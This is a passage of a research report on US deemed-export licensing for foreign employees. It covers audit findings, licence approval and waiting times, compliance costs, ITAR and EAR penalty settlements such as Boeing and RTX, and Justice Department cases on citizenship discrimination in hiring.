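The licensed technologies were also concentrated in a few fields. In GAO's figures, computers made up 32 percent of the licensed total, telecommunications and information security 26 percent, and electronics 25 percent. Propulsion and space vehicles made up 4 percent, but the State Department controlled most space hardware in those years, and its licenses are not in this count.

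Since October 2022, license counts for chip companies have missed some of the most sensitive work. That month the government put new controls on advanced computing and chipmaking technology for China but excluded certain releases to Chinese nationals inside the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. Without the exclusion, firms would have had to seek licenses for Chinese engineers already working on the newly controlled technology, but engineers it covers don't add to the license count. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) had issued an alert that the exclusion could pose a significant risk of unauthorized releases.

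### Most applicants get approval

Refusals are rare. In 2001, Commerce approved 822 of 825 deemed-export applications, according to a 2002 GAO report. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of all applications, denied 2 percent and returned 13 percent without a decision.

Applications involving China are approved less often. UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* quotes Senate testimony by Thea Rozman Kendler, then the Commerce official in charge of export licensing, that BIS and its partner agencies denied or returned about 26 percent of them. Her total explicitly includes deemed exports as well as goods, so the rate for Chinese employees alone could be higher or lower.

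The State Department's DDTC has a similar record. It approved 81 percent of license applications in fiscal year 2021 and denied 0.7 percent, according to *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. These percentages cover all DDTC export licenses and don't show how many applications concerned foreign employees or how those applications fared.

High approval rates are weak evidence that the rules cost little. A compliance officer who expects a refusal will usually advise the manager to hire somebody else, so the case never enters the license records. An approval can also come with conditions so tight that the engineer is of limited use to the team.

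### Why auditors distrusted the low numbers

The small number of licenses could mean that few foreign engineers handle controlled technology, or that many employers do not apply when they should. GAO and other auditors have worried about the second possibility since 2002.

GAO reported in 2002 that Commerce had no program to check whether employers obeyed the conditions on their licenses. It recommended that Commerce set one up with the Defense, State and Energy Departments and concentrate on the riskiest cases. GAO also found that Commerce was not screening thousands of people already in the country who had applied to change their immigration status, such as students moving into technology jobs, and recommended using all the immigration data the government held.

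Commerce started a monitoring program in fiscal year 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. It also cut its screening of visa applications from abroad, from about 54,000 in fiscal year 2001 to 150 in 2009. The 54,000 applications had led to only about 160 referrals to field offices. Commerce said it now followed leads and intelligence, and that this produced better investigations, but it gave GAO no documents to support the claim.

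Auditors also wanted Commerce to tell more employers about the rule. Commerce's inspector general found in 2004 that the department mostly spoke to organizations that already applied for licenses. GAO made a related recommendation about universities in 2006. According to a GAO page on the recommendations, Commerce responded by pointing to a 2007 outreach plan and a new Deemed Export Advisory Committee. For lack of money, Commerce reached only about 11 percent of the roughly 300 companies and universities it had meant to contact under the plan.

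GAO's later audit summarizes some of the views in the advisory committee's 2007 report. The committee thought deemed-export controls could significantly strengthen national security by keeping advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries and terrorists, but could also harm American companies and universities by imposing costs that their overseas competitors did not face. The labor market made this harm worse. In the US, 65 percent of manufacturers reported shortages of qualified employees, particularly engineers and scientists, and the committee noted that foreign nationals on H-1B visas could fill many of the vacancies.

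In 2011, GAO still found that many small and medium-sized companies did not know about the rule. Most of the officials and representatives of 33 organizations it interviewed in Washington, Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco agreed. The San Francisco Bay Area had close to 500 biotechnology companies, according to the FBI, and only a limited number of officials to visit them. The sample was not random, so the interviews cannot show how many companies were missing licenses.

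Commerce objected to GAO's comparison of visas with licenses, saying that about 0.3 percent of ordinary exports needed a license too, so the ratio for people was about right. GAO correctly replied that there was no reason for the two ratios to match. But GAO's own comparison has a similar weakness, which it partly conceded. Most visa holders need no license, because they work with uncontrolled technology or qualify for an exception, and Commerce pointed out that one exception covered nationals of three of the 13 countries. The gap between 1.05 million and 3,178 is therefore weak evidence of how many licenses were missing.

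GAO recommended that Commerce assess how many visa holders should have had licenses, and Commerce agreed. GAO also asked Commerce to report to Congress on the earlier recommendations, and Commerce took no position on that request. The export-control certification that employers now sign on Form I-129 resulted partly from these audits.

If auditors were right that many employers did not know about the rule, past compliance costs understate the cost of full compliance, because those employers were spending nothing on licenses. Stricter enforcement would have raised the total cost without any change in the law.

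Some employers applied for licenses they did not need. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency, applied for 37 deemed-export licenses on Commerce's advice. Commerce spent 17 months processing them before it told the agency that it no longer had to apply.

The confusion was about when information on a controlled machine counts as "use" technology. Commerce interpreted the term to mean only information needed for all six of these activities: operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the machine. A scientist who learns only how to operate it therefore receives no "use" technology. The aim was to let foreign researchers run equipment without learning enough to copy it. Commerce's inspector general warned in 2004 that people misunderstood the definition, and Commerce issued a clarification in 2006 but did not change the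 wording. The episode with the National Institutes of Health suggests that Commerce's own staff were still unsure what it meant.

### Waiting times have grown

Average processing times rose sharply after 2023:

| Period | Applications covered | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | All BIS applications | About 40 |
| Fiscal year 2022 | Applications involving China | About 77 |
| Fiscal year 2023 | All BIS applications | 38 |
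| Calendar year 2024 | All BIS applications | 60 |
| First half of 2025 | Chip companies' exports | 76 |
| Calendar year 2025 | All BIS applications | 62 |

The 2022 figures come from congressional testimony covered by David Shepardson of Reuters. The full-year averages for 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The report calls 62 days well within the law's 90-day benchmark and says that a 43-day government shutdown late in the year slowed reviews.

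The chip industry's figure is higher than BIS's average. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported an average of 76 days for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026), which also describes a logjam at the department. The association has an interest in faster licensing. Its figure can still be accurate without contradicting BIS's, because it covers only one industry and half a year.

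BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal year 2023, but took an average of 62 days, over 60 percent longer. On the published numbers, then, a larger caseload doesn't explain the slowdown. The average leaves out applications still pending at the end of the year, so if many of those were old, applicants waited longer in 2025 than the average suggests.

None of these averages is specific to employees. Reviewing a person's education, jobs and military service could take more or less time than checking the buyer of a machine part. For a Chinese engineer, the 2022 China average is probably a better guide than the average for all applications, although it too mostly reflects goods. It predates the general slowdown, so a firm seeking a license for a Chinese engineer today would be prudent to plan for at least three months.

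A firm that first needs BIS to classify its technology may wait much longer. BIS took an average of 201 days to answer the 3,700 classification requests it closed in fiscal year 2023, more than five times its average for a license application that year. Most firms can avoid this wait by classifying the technology themselves, but they then bear the risk of getting it wrong.

### The paperwork is cheap and the wait is expensive

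The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to estimate how many hours their forms take the public to complete. Such estimates produce small totals for deemed exports, even with a generous allowance of time. If one application takes a compliance specialist and an engineer 20 hours of work between them, at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. If each of the 568 people in GAO's count for 2009 had needed one such application, their employers would have spent about $1.1 million in total. Even twice that amount would be trivial for the industries involved.

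The hours spent on a form do not include the work of limiting access once the license arrives, or the time a manager spends rearranging a project around its conditions. The largest omitted cost is usually the employee's waiting time. An engineer might cost her employer $250,000 a year in pay and overheads. BIS's 2025 average of 62 days is 17 percent of a year, so if she could do nothing useful until the license came, the wait would cost about $42,000, or 21 times as much as the application.

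Few employers would leave her idle for two months. If she does other work worth half as much to the firm, the cost falls to about $21,000. If the firm delays her start date instead, it saves her salary but goes without an engineer it needs, and she may take another job in the meantime. These figures are illustrative, and the actual cost depends mainly on how much uncontrolled work the firm can give her. A large company with many commercial products probably has plenty, while a start-up whose only product is controlled may have none.

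Renewals should cost much less, because the firm can apply while the old license is still valid. But processing times have been unpredictable since 2023, so the firm has to apply early. If the old license expires first, the engineer loses access to her project until the new one arrives.

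## Penalties when foreign staff see controlled data without a license

If a foreign engineer keeps opening controlled files after her license expires, her employer is exporting without a license. The same is true if the employer never applied for a license or wrongly decided that the files didn't need one. The government can fine a company for each violation and take away its right to export. If the violation was willful, the government can also prosecute the company and the people responsible.

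### The legal maximums

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal penalty per violation | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Loss of export rights | Denial of export privileges | Debarment, generally for three years |

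The EAR figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, and the ITAR civil maximum comes from a State Department rule in the Federal Register. The ITAR criminal maximum is in the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind those regulations. Agencies normally raise the civil amounts every January, but the 2025 figures still apply. The law bases the adjustment on October's inflation figure, and the government shutdown left none for October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

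The alternative maximum of twice the transaction's value matters a great deal for shipments but probably very little for staff access. Employees pay nothing to read a drawing, and license applicants usually enter the value as $1. The fixed maximum is therefore likely to be the limit in a staff-access case, and the EAR's fixed maximum is less than a third of the ITAR's.

BIS wants higher maximum fines under the EAR. Its head of enforcement told a House subcommittee that the current ones were too low to deter violators, and compared them with the ITAR's (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). A bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the EAR maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, which would make the maximum fines in staff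 cases nearly the same under the two regimes.

With a fixed limit per violation, a firm's exposure depends on how the government counts violations.

### Downloads from Boeing's library

In February 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle 199 ITAR charges. The *Proposed Charging Letter* from the State Department's DDTC lists the charges, 127 of which concerned foreign-person employees and contractors.

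Most of the 127 involved the Boeing Library System, the company's store of technical documents. Between 2013 and 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded controlled technical data from it 25 times. The files related to several American military systems, including the F-22 fighter and the Apache helicopter. Employees and contractors in 18 other countries made another 80 unauthorized downloads between 2013 and 2018. The government reviewed copies of the files and concluded that some of the exports to China had harmed national security, and that one to Russia could have done so.

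The library evidently had no reliable check on who opened which documents. Staff anywhere can search a company-wide library, which makes it useful but also dangerous once it holds a few controlled documents.

The other 22 staff charges came from smaller mistakes in Australia and India. In October 2019 Boeing sent data on the new Air Force One aircraft to five employees at its engineering center in India, mixed in with a larger delivery of technology under the EAR. Boeing promised training and revised procedures. Ten months later, an employee forwarded an email containing more controlled Air Force One documents to two people at the same center. In Australia, a contract employee with access to classified data moved to an employer that State had not approved. Boeing took more than seven months to apply for a new license and then left the new employer off the application.

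DDTC counted each library download as one violation. But when Boeing sent two documents to five people in India, DDTC counted five violations, one for each recipient. By that method, an email to a mailing list that includes a hundred foreign engineers could produce a hundred charges.

Nearly all of these employees and contractors worked outside the United States, so the case is only a partial guide to the cost of giving foreign colleagues access in an American office. The clearest release on American soil was to customers, five Lebanese military pilots who attended drone training at a Boeing subsidiary in Washington State. There they learned about a data link that the State Department's conditions of approval barred the company from sharing with them. The program manager had emailed a colleague about the limits, but the colleague had not noticed the email.

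The remaining 72 charges were for other conduct, such as Boeing's misclassification of Apache parts and a subsidiary compliance specialist's fabrication of five export licenses. DDTC agreed a single sum of $51 million for all the charges. An equal split would attribute about $33 million of it to the staff charges, but the downloads in China probably added more to the penalty than the Australian paperwork did, since DDTC named harm to national security and exports to a proscribed country as aggravating factors. The average was about $256,000 per charge, roughly a fifth of the $1.2 million maximum given in DDTC's letter.

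### Misclassified data at RTX

RTX, the defense company that owns Raytheon, agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million for 750 violations. This was the largest standalone export penalty the State Department had ever issued, according to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024). Most of the violations involved an aerospace firm that RTX had acquired in 2018.

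RTX's failure came at an earlier step than Boeing's: RTX and its affiliates had treated some military data as civilian technology under the EAR when the ITAR covered it. As a result, Chinese employees received technical data on the E-3 Sentry, a radar surveillance aircraft, and the KC-390, a military transport plane, according to WTTL's *RTX*. JD Supra reports that staff at Collins Aerospace, an RTX business, routinely released controlled data to foreign colleagues between 2014 and 2023 because they had misapplied the ITAR's "specially designed" test, which helps determine whether a part made for military equipment is itself controlled.

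A classification error is hard to catch because every later safeguard relies on the classification. If a file is mislabeled, a working access system can still let in the wrong people, and an auditor who compares the access log with the label will find no problem. The error matters most for nationals of countries such as China, whom the State Department would be expected to refuse a license.

Much of the RTX case was unrelated to staff access in the United States. RTX had also exported classified defense articles without authorization and broken the terms of its licenses, and employees had carried controlled data to China, Russia, Iran and Lebanon. Breaking Defense reports that one employee who repeatedly visited Lebanon had a laptop with technical information on three types of missile, and that State found this had harmed national security. DDTC settled all the charges together for $200 million,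 so that figure overstates the penalty for letting foreign engineers read controlled drawings. The average per charge was about $267,000, close to Boeing's.

### Workers whose status nobody had checked

The best guide to the penalties for unlicensed staff access is a much smaller settlement, in which Precision Castparts, an Oregon manufacturer of metal parts, agreed in 2024 to pay $3 million for 24 violations. All of them concerned foreign-person employees working in the United States.

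The employees worked for Mold Masters, a subsidiary that Precision Castparts bought in 2018. The controlled data involved tools and wax patterns for casting engine blades for the most modern fighter aircraft. The employees came from Mexico, El Salvador, Honduras, Bhutan, Peru and Burundi. All were allowed to work in the United States, but the subsidiary's previous owners had not checked whether the people they hired for these jobs were US persons, according to Export Compliance Daily. The violations continued through 2019 because the employees kept working under the same conditions after the sale.

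Company spokesman David Dugan said Precision Castparts discovered the problem while integrating the new business and disclosed it, as reported in Daily Tidings' *Oregon's Precision Castparts Settles Export Violations Claims For $3 Million*. The company also pointed out that the components never left the country, but that is not a defense to a charge of releasing data to employees.

Employers can easily make this mistake because they all check that new hires may work in the United States, and a manager could reasonably assume that anyone who passes may do any job in the plant. But an employer that tries to avoid it by turning away noncitizens can break discrimination law.

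The penalty came to $125,000 per charge, about half the average at Boeing and RTX, perhaps because none of the six countries is a military rival of the United States. It still totaled $3 million, even though the case involved no Chinese or Russian employees and the company fully disclosed the violations.

Precision Castparts and RTX both inherited practices from firms they had bought. A buyer therefore has to check both what the target shipped and who could see its controlled files, ideally before the sale closes.

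Small manufacturers also risk whistleblower lawsuits from their own employees. Crowell & Moring's *An ITAR-ly Critical Reminder of Cybersecurity Requirements* describes one against Swiss Automation, a machining company that supplied larger defense contractors. The whistleblower alleged that the company had let numerous foreign persons see controlled data without authorization, had failed to protect blueprints and machining diagrams, and had falsely certified on its invoices that it complied with the ITAR. The Justice Department later settled with the company over cybersecurity requirements, so the claims about foreign persons remain allegations. This kind of lawsuit could still be expensive for a small supplier, because it treats an export violation as cheating on government work.

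### Oversight and compliance spending

The State Department usually lets a company keep part of the penalty if it spends the money on compliance. It also assigns someone to check that the company does.

| Settlement | Total penalty | Suspended for compliance | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR, 2018 | $30 million | $15 million | External official, two external audits |
| Boeing, 2024 | $51 million | $24 million | External officer, two external audits |
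| RTX, 2024 | $200 million | $100 million | External officer for at least two years, at least one external audit |
| Precision Castparts, 2024 | $3 million | $1 million | Internal officer for at least two years, one external audit |
| BAE Systems, Inc., 2026 | $36 million | $18 million | External officer for at least two years, at least one external audit |

The Boeing terms come from the U.S. Department of State (2024), the RTX terms from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations*, and the Precision Castparts terms from a copy of the State Department's announcement. JD Supra called FLIR's settlement precedent-setting because the State Department required the thermal camera maker to hire an outside overseer. External oversight has since become common in large cases. Precision Castparts could appoint one of its own people instead, which is a considerable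 saving for a company with a $3 million penalty.

In August 2026, BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British defense company, agreed to a $36 million settlement with the State Department over 104 charges, including 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China. *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (Lester, 2026) mentions no charges about foreign-person employees, so the amount is weak evidence of the penalty for giving such staff unlicensed access. But BAE attributed the violations to thin written procedures, inexperienced compliance staff, poor management of agreements and inadequate systems for tracking authorizations, and these weaknesses would just as easily let foreign staff see the wrong files.

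Within six months, BAE must strengthen its procedures and training, and review which of its products and data fall under the ITAR. It must also install an automated export compliance system. The review is probably a large job, since engineers have to help classify old products as well as new ones.

The suspended amounts are the best public figures for the cost of repairing a failed compliance program. RTX's $100 million is about twice what all the companies in the 2007 space industry study together spent on export compliance in an average year. But RTX is far bigger than most of those companies, and its agreement runs for three years and covers much more than employees' access.

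The suspended money differs from a fine because it pays for staff, software and audits that the company can go on using, some of which it would have needed anyway. But the settlement figures leave out the cost of lawyers who investigated the violations, engineers who searched years of files for them, and any projects that stopped in the meantime. These costs start before the company knows what the penalty will be. Boeing made its first disclosure in the case in December 2017, more than six years before the settlement, and signed agreements that gave the government extra time to bring charges.

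Debarment could be much worse than any of this, because a debarred company cannot take part in exports under the ITAR. According to the Boeing letter, the ban generally lasts three years and continues after that until State approves reinstatement. State chose not to debar BAE, citing its disclosures, cooperation and improvements. State can also make payment of a fine a condition for issuing or keeping any license, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Civil penalty*. A firm that disputes a fine could therefore be unable to get a license for its next foreign engineer.

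BIS can impose a comparable sanction by denying a company its export privileges. The company may not then participate in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other companies may not deal with it in such transactions. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company, to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen.

### Fines under the EAR

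BIS has become much more aggressive about penalties, but its biggest recent cases were about sales to customers. Peters listed a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment; a $95 million penalty against Cadence, which makes chip-design software; and one of $1.5 million against Exyte. All three cases involved companies on the Entity List. The Applied Materials penalty was the legal maximum, which reaches that size only when the transactions are worth a great deal. These figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating what a technology firm would pay for letting an engineer read controlled source code.

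In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 actions averaged about $250,000 each. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, nearly nine for every completed action, and these normally carry no fine. The figures cover every kind of EAR violation, so they cannot show how BIS treats employers specifically, but they suggest that a first, minor and unintended release to an employee is more likely to lead to a warning letter than a publicized penalty.

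BIS can put heavy pressure on a small company without immediately collecting a fine. Plexon, a Texas maker of neuroscience equipment, exported about $180,000 worth of recording systems to a listed Chinese military research institution. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports that the company agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, more than nine times the value of the goods. BIS suspended the whole penalty for five years and will waive it if Plexon completes an external audit and commits no more violations. A five-year denial of export privileges is suspended on similar terms. This case involved shipped goods rather than foreign staff seeing controlled data.

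FLIR's later record is a reason not to expect too much from outside oversight. In February 2026 the company, now called Teledyne FLIR, agreed to pay $1 million for 19 alleged EAR violations between 2017 and 2024 (Wise, 2026, *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million For Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*). These mostly involved camera exports rather than staff access, and they fall under a different agency from the 2018 settlement. Still, the charges cover a period that extends well past the external official's appointment.

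### Whether to report a violation

The State Department "strongly encourages" firms that discover an unlicensed release to disclose it, according to the ITAR text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Violations and penalties*. Boeing, RTX and Precision Castparts disclosed all the violations covered by their settlements, and BAE disclosed all but one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations* (2026).

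These companies still paid heavy penalties even though they had disclosed their violations. DDTC told Boeing that the company would have faced more charges or a higher penalty without its disclosures, its cooperation and the extra time it had given the department, but did not say how much higher. Nobody outside the department can calculate the reduction, because the settlements include no similar company that was caught without having disclosed.

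Disclosure has a clearer benefit in criminal cases. Under a policy announced in March 2026, the Justice Department declines to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The department's national security division first applied the policy to Bosch, the German engineering company, over exports to Huawei, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. BIS still imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the exports. The law allowed a penalty of up to twice their value.

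A defense firm probably has strong reasons to disclose a violation, because it needs the State Department's approval for future work and its own employees may know what happened. A technology company that finds one questionable release of moderately sensitive code has a harder choice, because the likely fine is small, whatever the legal maximum, and an internal investigation may cost more.

### What a typical firm should expect to pay

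Settlements are good evidence of how controls fail, because DDTC describes the failures in detail and companies have little reason to admit to mistakes they did not make. They don't show how often controls fail, because they leave out firms that never noticed a release, noticed one and said nothing, or reported one and received only a warning. Even in the Boeing case, DDTC had to estimate some of the numbers, partly because several of the company's disclosures were only summaries, and Boeing could not say how many people had made the 80 downloads outside China.

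The 2024 settlements with Boeing, RTX and Precision Castparts total $254 million, or about $17,500 for each of the roughly 14,500 firms registered with DDTC. Without RTX, the average is about $3,700. Both of these rough figures overstate what firms paid over foreign employees' access, because the settlements also covered other conduct and 2024 had a record penalty. The figures also leave out legal costs and any smaller cases that year.

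Only about one registrant in 4,800 was party to one of these three settlements, so the average is unrepresentative of almost every firm. Exposure is very low for a firm with no foreign employees and far above average for one with hundreds of foreign engineers and a single shared document library. The second firm could accumulate violations for years before anyone looked at the logs.

Even so, $17,500 is far less than the roughly $270,000 that space companies spent per export specialist in 2006. An average firm that cared only about expected fines would struggle to justify hiring one. Defense firms hire them anyway, most likely because they cannot get licenses or keep their customers without a working compliance program, and because a three-year ban could put a company that depends on defense exports out of business.

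## Penalties for excluding workers who needed no license

A firm that hires only US citizens to avoid export penalties usually breaks a different law. Several groups of noncitizens need no license to see controlled technology, and they also have a legal right not to lose a job over their citizenship.

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with more than three employees from discriminating against a "protected individual" in hiring or firing because of citizenship status. Protected individuals are US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents. The rule is in section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, and the Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section enforces it.

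An employer may lawfully restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, but not because a private customer prefers it. An employer may also choose a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but that exception covers only choices between individual candidates and does not justify a blanket policy.

The ITAR and the EAR "don't contain employment or hiring requirements", according to the Justice Department's fact sheet for employers, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). The department first issued the fact sheet in April 2023 and revised it in March 2024. It was still on the department's website in July 2025, and the same position appears in a settlement from November 2025.

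The two bodies of law match closely because the ITAR use section 1324b's list of protected individuals to help define who is a US person. The one exception is that a permanent resident who does not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible generally loses the protection against citizenship-status discrimination but remains a US person for export purposes. Few employers will know which of their applicants with green cards have lost this protection, so it is safer to treat them all as protected.

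### Temporary visa holders

Engineers on H-1B and other temporary visas are not protected individuals, so section 1324b's citizenship rule does not stop an employer from declining to seek a license for them or declining to hire them, whether or not they need one. A British engineer, for example, might need no license to see a firm's EAR technology, but she would still have no citizenship-status claim if the firm hired only US persons.

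She does have protection against national-origin discrimination. Section 1324b extends that protection to everyone authorized to work, except where Title VII of the Civil Rights Act already covers the case, as it does at larger employers. A firm that applies for licenses for British and Indian candidates but refuses to consider anyone of Chinese origin takes a serious risk. If the chip company kept its Chinese-born Canadian engineer off the commercial processor because of her birthplace, it would misapply the EAR, which treat her as Canadian, and give her evidence for a national-origin claim.

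Some lawyers think the Justice Department expects more of employers than the statute requires. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* describes the department as concerned about simple "U.S. person-only" hiring policies. Another JD Supra article says the department expects employers to allow reasonable time to get a license for a foreign person. The current fact sheet mentions no such waiting period, but it tells employers generally not to limit hiring by immigration status unless a law or contract requires it, and warns that other federal, state and local laws may also apply. So declining to seek a license is probably lawful under section 1324b, but a firm should present it as its own business decision and never tell a candidate that export law forbids hiring them.

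### Clifford Chance and Honda Aircraft

In 2017 the law firm Clifford Chance needed people to review documents containing ITAR data. It excluded noncitizens and US citizens who held a second nationality. The Justice Department found that the restriction affected 36 positions over about three months and that the firm had removed three people from their jobs. The ITAR did not require the firm to exclude the dual citizens, because a US citizen with a second nationality is not a foreign person under those regulations.

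Clifford Chance said it had tried in good faith to obey the ITAR. The Justice Department's 2018 *Settlement Agreement* with the firm records the department's view that the discrimination law has no good-faith exception. The firm admitted no violation and paid a $132,000 civil penalty. It also offered the three people lost wages, including $750 for one and $1,792 for another. For two years, its Washington office had to log every client request to restrict staffing by citizenship, along with the legal basis, and tell the client about the discrimination rules.

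Honda Aircraft, which makes business jets in North Carolina, published at least 25 job postings between August 2015 and December 2016 that were open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and permanent residents, according to the Justice Department. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under* (2019) explains that the company had misread "U.S. persons" as meaning just those two groups, when the term also covers refugees and people with asylum.

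Honda Aircraft changed its policy once it learned of the investigation, and it paid $44,626 in 2019. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* required a trained employee to approve every job posting before publication. The company also had to stop asking about citizenship for jobs that required no access to controlled material.

Other employers have made similar mistakes. The Justice Department found that Setpoint Systems, a Utah engineering company, hired only citizens for professional jobs from 2015 to 2017 because it misunderstood the ITAR. Aero Precision, a firearm manufacturer, limited hiring to citizens and permanent residents, and the department required it to retrain staff and review its policies.

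### How one form got General Motors into trouble

General Motors did hire noncitizens. Its trouble came from the paperwork it asked them for.

Every US employer must complete Form I-9 to confirm that a new hire may work in the country. The worker chooses which documents to show from official lists. A permanent resident can show either a green card or a driver's license and an unrestricted Social Security card, which together prove permission to work without revealing that she is a permanent resident.

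An export check needs the information that those two documents leave out. An employer that runs both checks at once will tend to insist on the green card, and the worker loses her choice of documents because she will reasonably think she must produce it to keep the job. Under Section 1324b, demanding extra or specific I-9 documents is an unfair employment practice if the employer does so with intent to discriminate.

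The Justice Department concluded that General Motors had improperly combined the two processes from at least July 2019 until May 2021, and had asked newly hired noncitizens for unnecessary documents as a result. Until at least September 2021, the company also required permanent residents to provide an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The passport was unnecessary for the export check because permanent residents are US persons.

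The company denied breaking the law, and no judge ruled on the matter. It paid $365,000 in 2023 and accepted two years of monitoring. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with General Motors required it to:

- collect export documents in a process clearly separate from the I-9
- name a different contact person for each process
- store the two sets of documents apart, even when they were copies of the same card
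- keep any note about export controls off the I-9
- explain the legal basis whenever a form asked about citizenship for export purposes

It also had to train everyone responsible for either process, along with recruiters for its US jobs, and send the department its I-9 records every six months. At a company the size of General Motors, the staff time for this could plausibly have cost as much as the fine.

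### A lawful order of questions

The Justice Department does not prescribe a sequence for screening new hires. Its fact sheet and settlements suggest something like this:

1. Before advertising the job, decide whether it involves controlled technology. If it doesn't, ask no export questions at all.
2. Write the advertisement without any citizenship requirement, unless a law or government contract imposes one. If it mentions export controls, make clear that US persons include permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as well as citizens.
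3. Choose the candidate on qualifications.
4. Explain that the job involves controlled technology, and ask whether the candidate belongs to any of the US-person groups, without asking which one. If the firm wants proof, accept any document that settles the point. A candidate who says yes and proves it has no more export questions to answer.
5. If the answer is no, ask for the citizenships and permanent residencies that the relevant regulations count, and work out whether the firm needs a license.
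6. Complete the I-9 separately, with the new hire choosing the documents.

The fact sheet does not specify whether the fourth step should come before or after a job offer. Waiting until after the offer makes it harder for a rejected applicant to claim that the firm turned him down because of his answer. But the firm may then learn that its chosen candidate needs a license that could take months to get, or that the State Department would probably refuse. Asking every finalist the same question is a reasonable compromise for jobs that consist almost entirely of controlled work, though the firm then has to be able to show that it did not reject any protected candidate because of the answer.

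If the candidate does need a license, the firm can withhold the controlled files until the license is granted. The settlements with Clifford Chance and Honda Aircraft expressly preserve an employer's right to follow the regulations' limits on data access.

### The SpaceX case

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and had refused to consider or hire them. For the first two years of that period, the department said, SpaceX hired only citizens and permanent residents. The jobs included rocket and software engineers, but also cooks, baristas and dishwashers. The government wanted back pay, civil penalties and changes to the company's policies.

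The government argued that SpaceX had no legal reason to exclude refugees and people granted asylum. Like citizens, they may see controlled technology without a license, and their permission to live and work in the country does not expire.

SpaceX denied wrongdoing. General Counsel News' *US Department of Justice Drops Immigration Case Against SpaceX* reports that the company told the court that export law imposes "strict limitations on whom it can employ" and that its strict procedures for complying also helped prevent unlawful discrimination. SpaceX called the government's case "factually and legally insupportable", according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Wins Order Blocking Anti-Refugee Bias Lawsuit by US* (2023). It also sued to stop the proceedings, arguing that the administrative judges who hear such cases held their posts unconstitutionally.

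Only that last argument worked, at least provisionally. In November 2023, a federal court in Texas halted the Justice Department's case until it could decide SpaceX's own lawsuit, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) reported. The court never decided that lawsuit, and in February 2025, a month into the new Trump administration, the Justice Department asked to drop its case. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* noted that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had backed Trump's campaign and was by then leading the administration's cost-cutting effort.

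An administrative judge dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2025, and the Texas court then dismissed SpaceX's lawsuit as moot, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. JURIST's *US DOJ seeks to drop lawsuit accusing SpaceX of immigrant discrimination* (2025) explains that the complaint's dismissal was with prejudice, which prevents the Justice Department from filing the same case again.

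No court ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated. The government had the better legal argument, because the export regulations count refugees and people with asylum as US persons. SpaceX's statement about strict limits fairly describes how export law affects visa holders in practice, but the government's complaint was not about them.

### Enforcement since the dismissal

Other employers can still face enforcement. In November 2025, nine months after dropping the SpaceX case, the Justice Department settled with Jonal Laboratories over the same kind of policy. The *Settlement Agreement* describes a two-year policy of hiring only citizens and permanent residents for every job, adopted partly because the company misunderstood the ITAR. Jonal had never announced the policy and had no chance to apply it to anyone. The company denied liability and paid no penalty, but agreed to train its staff,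 rewrite its policies and send the department a yearly list of new hires with their citizenship status.

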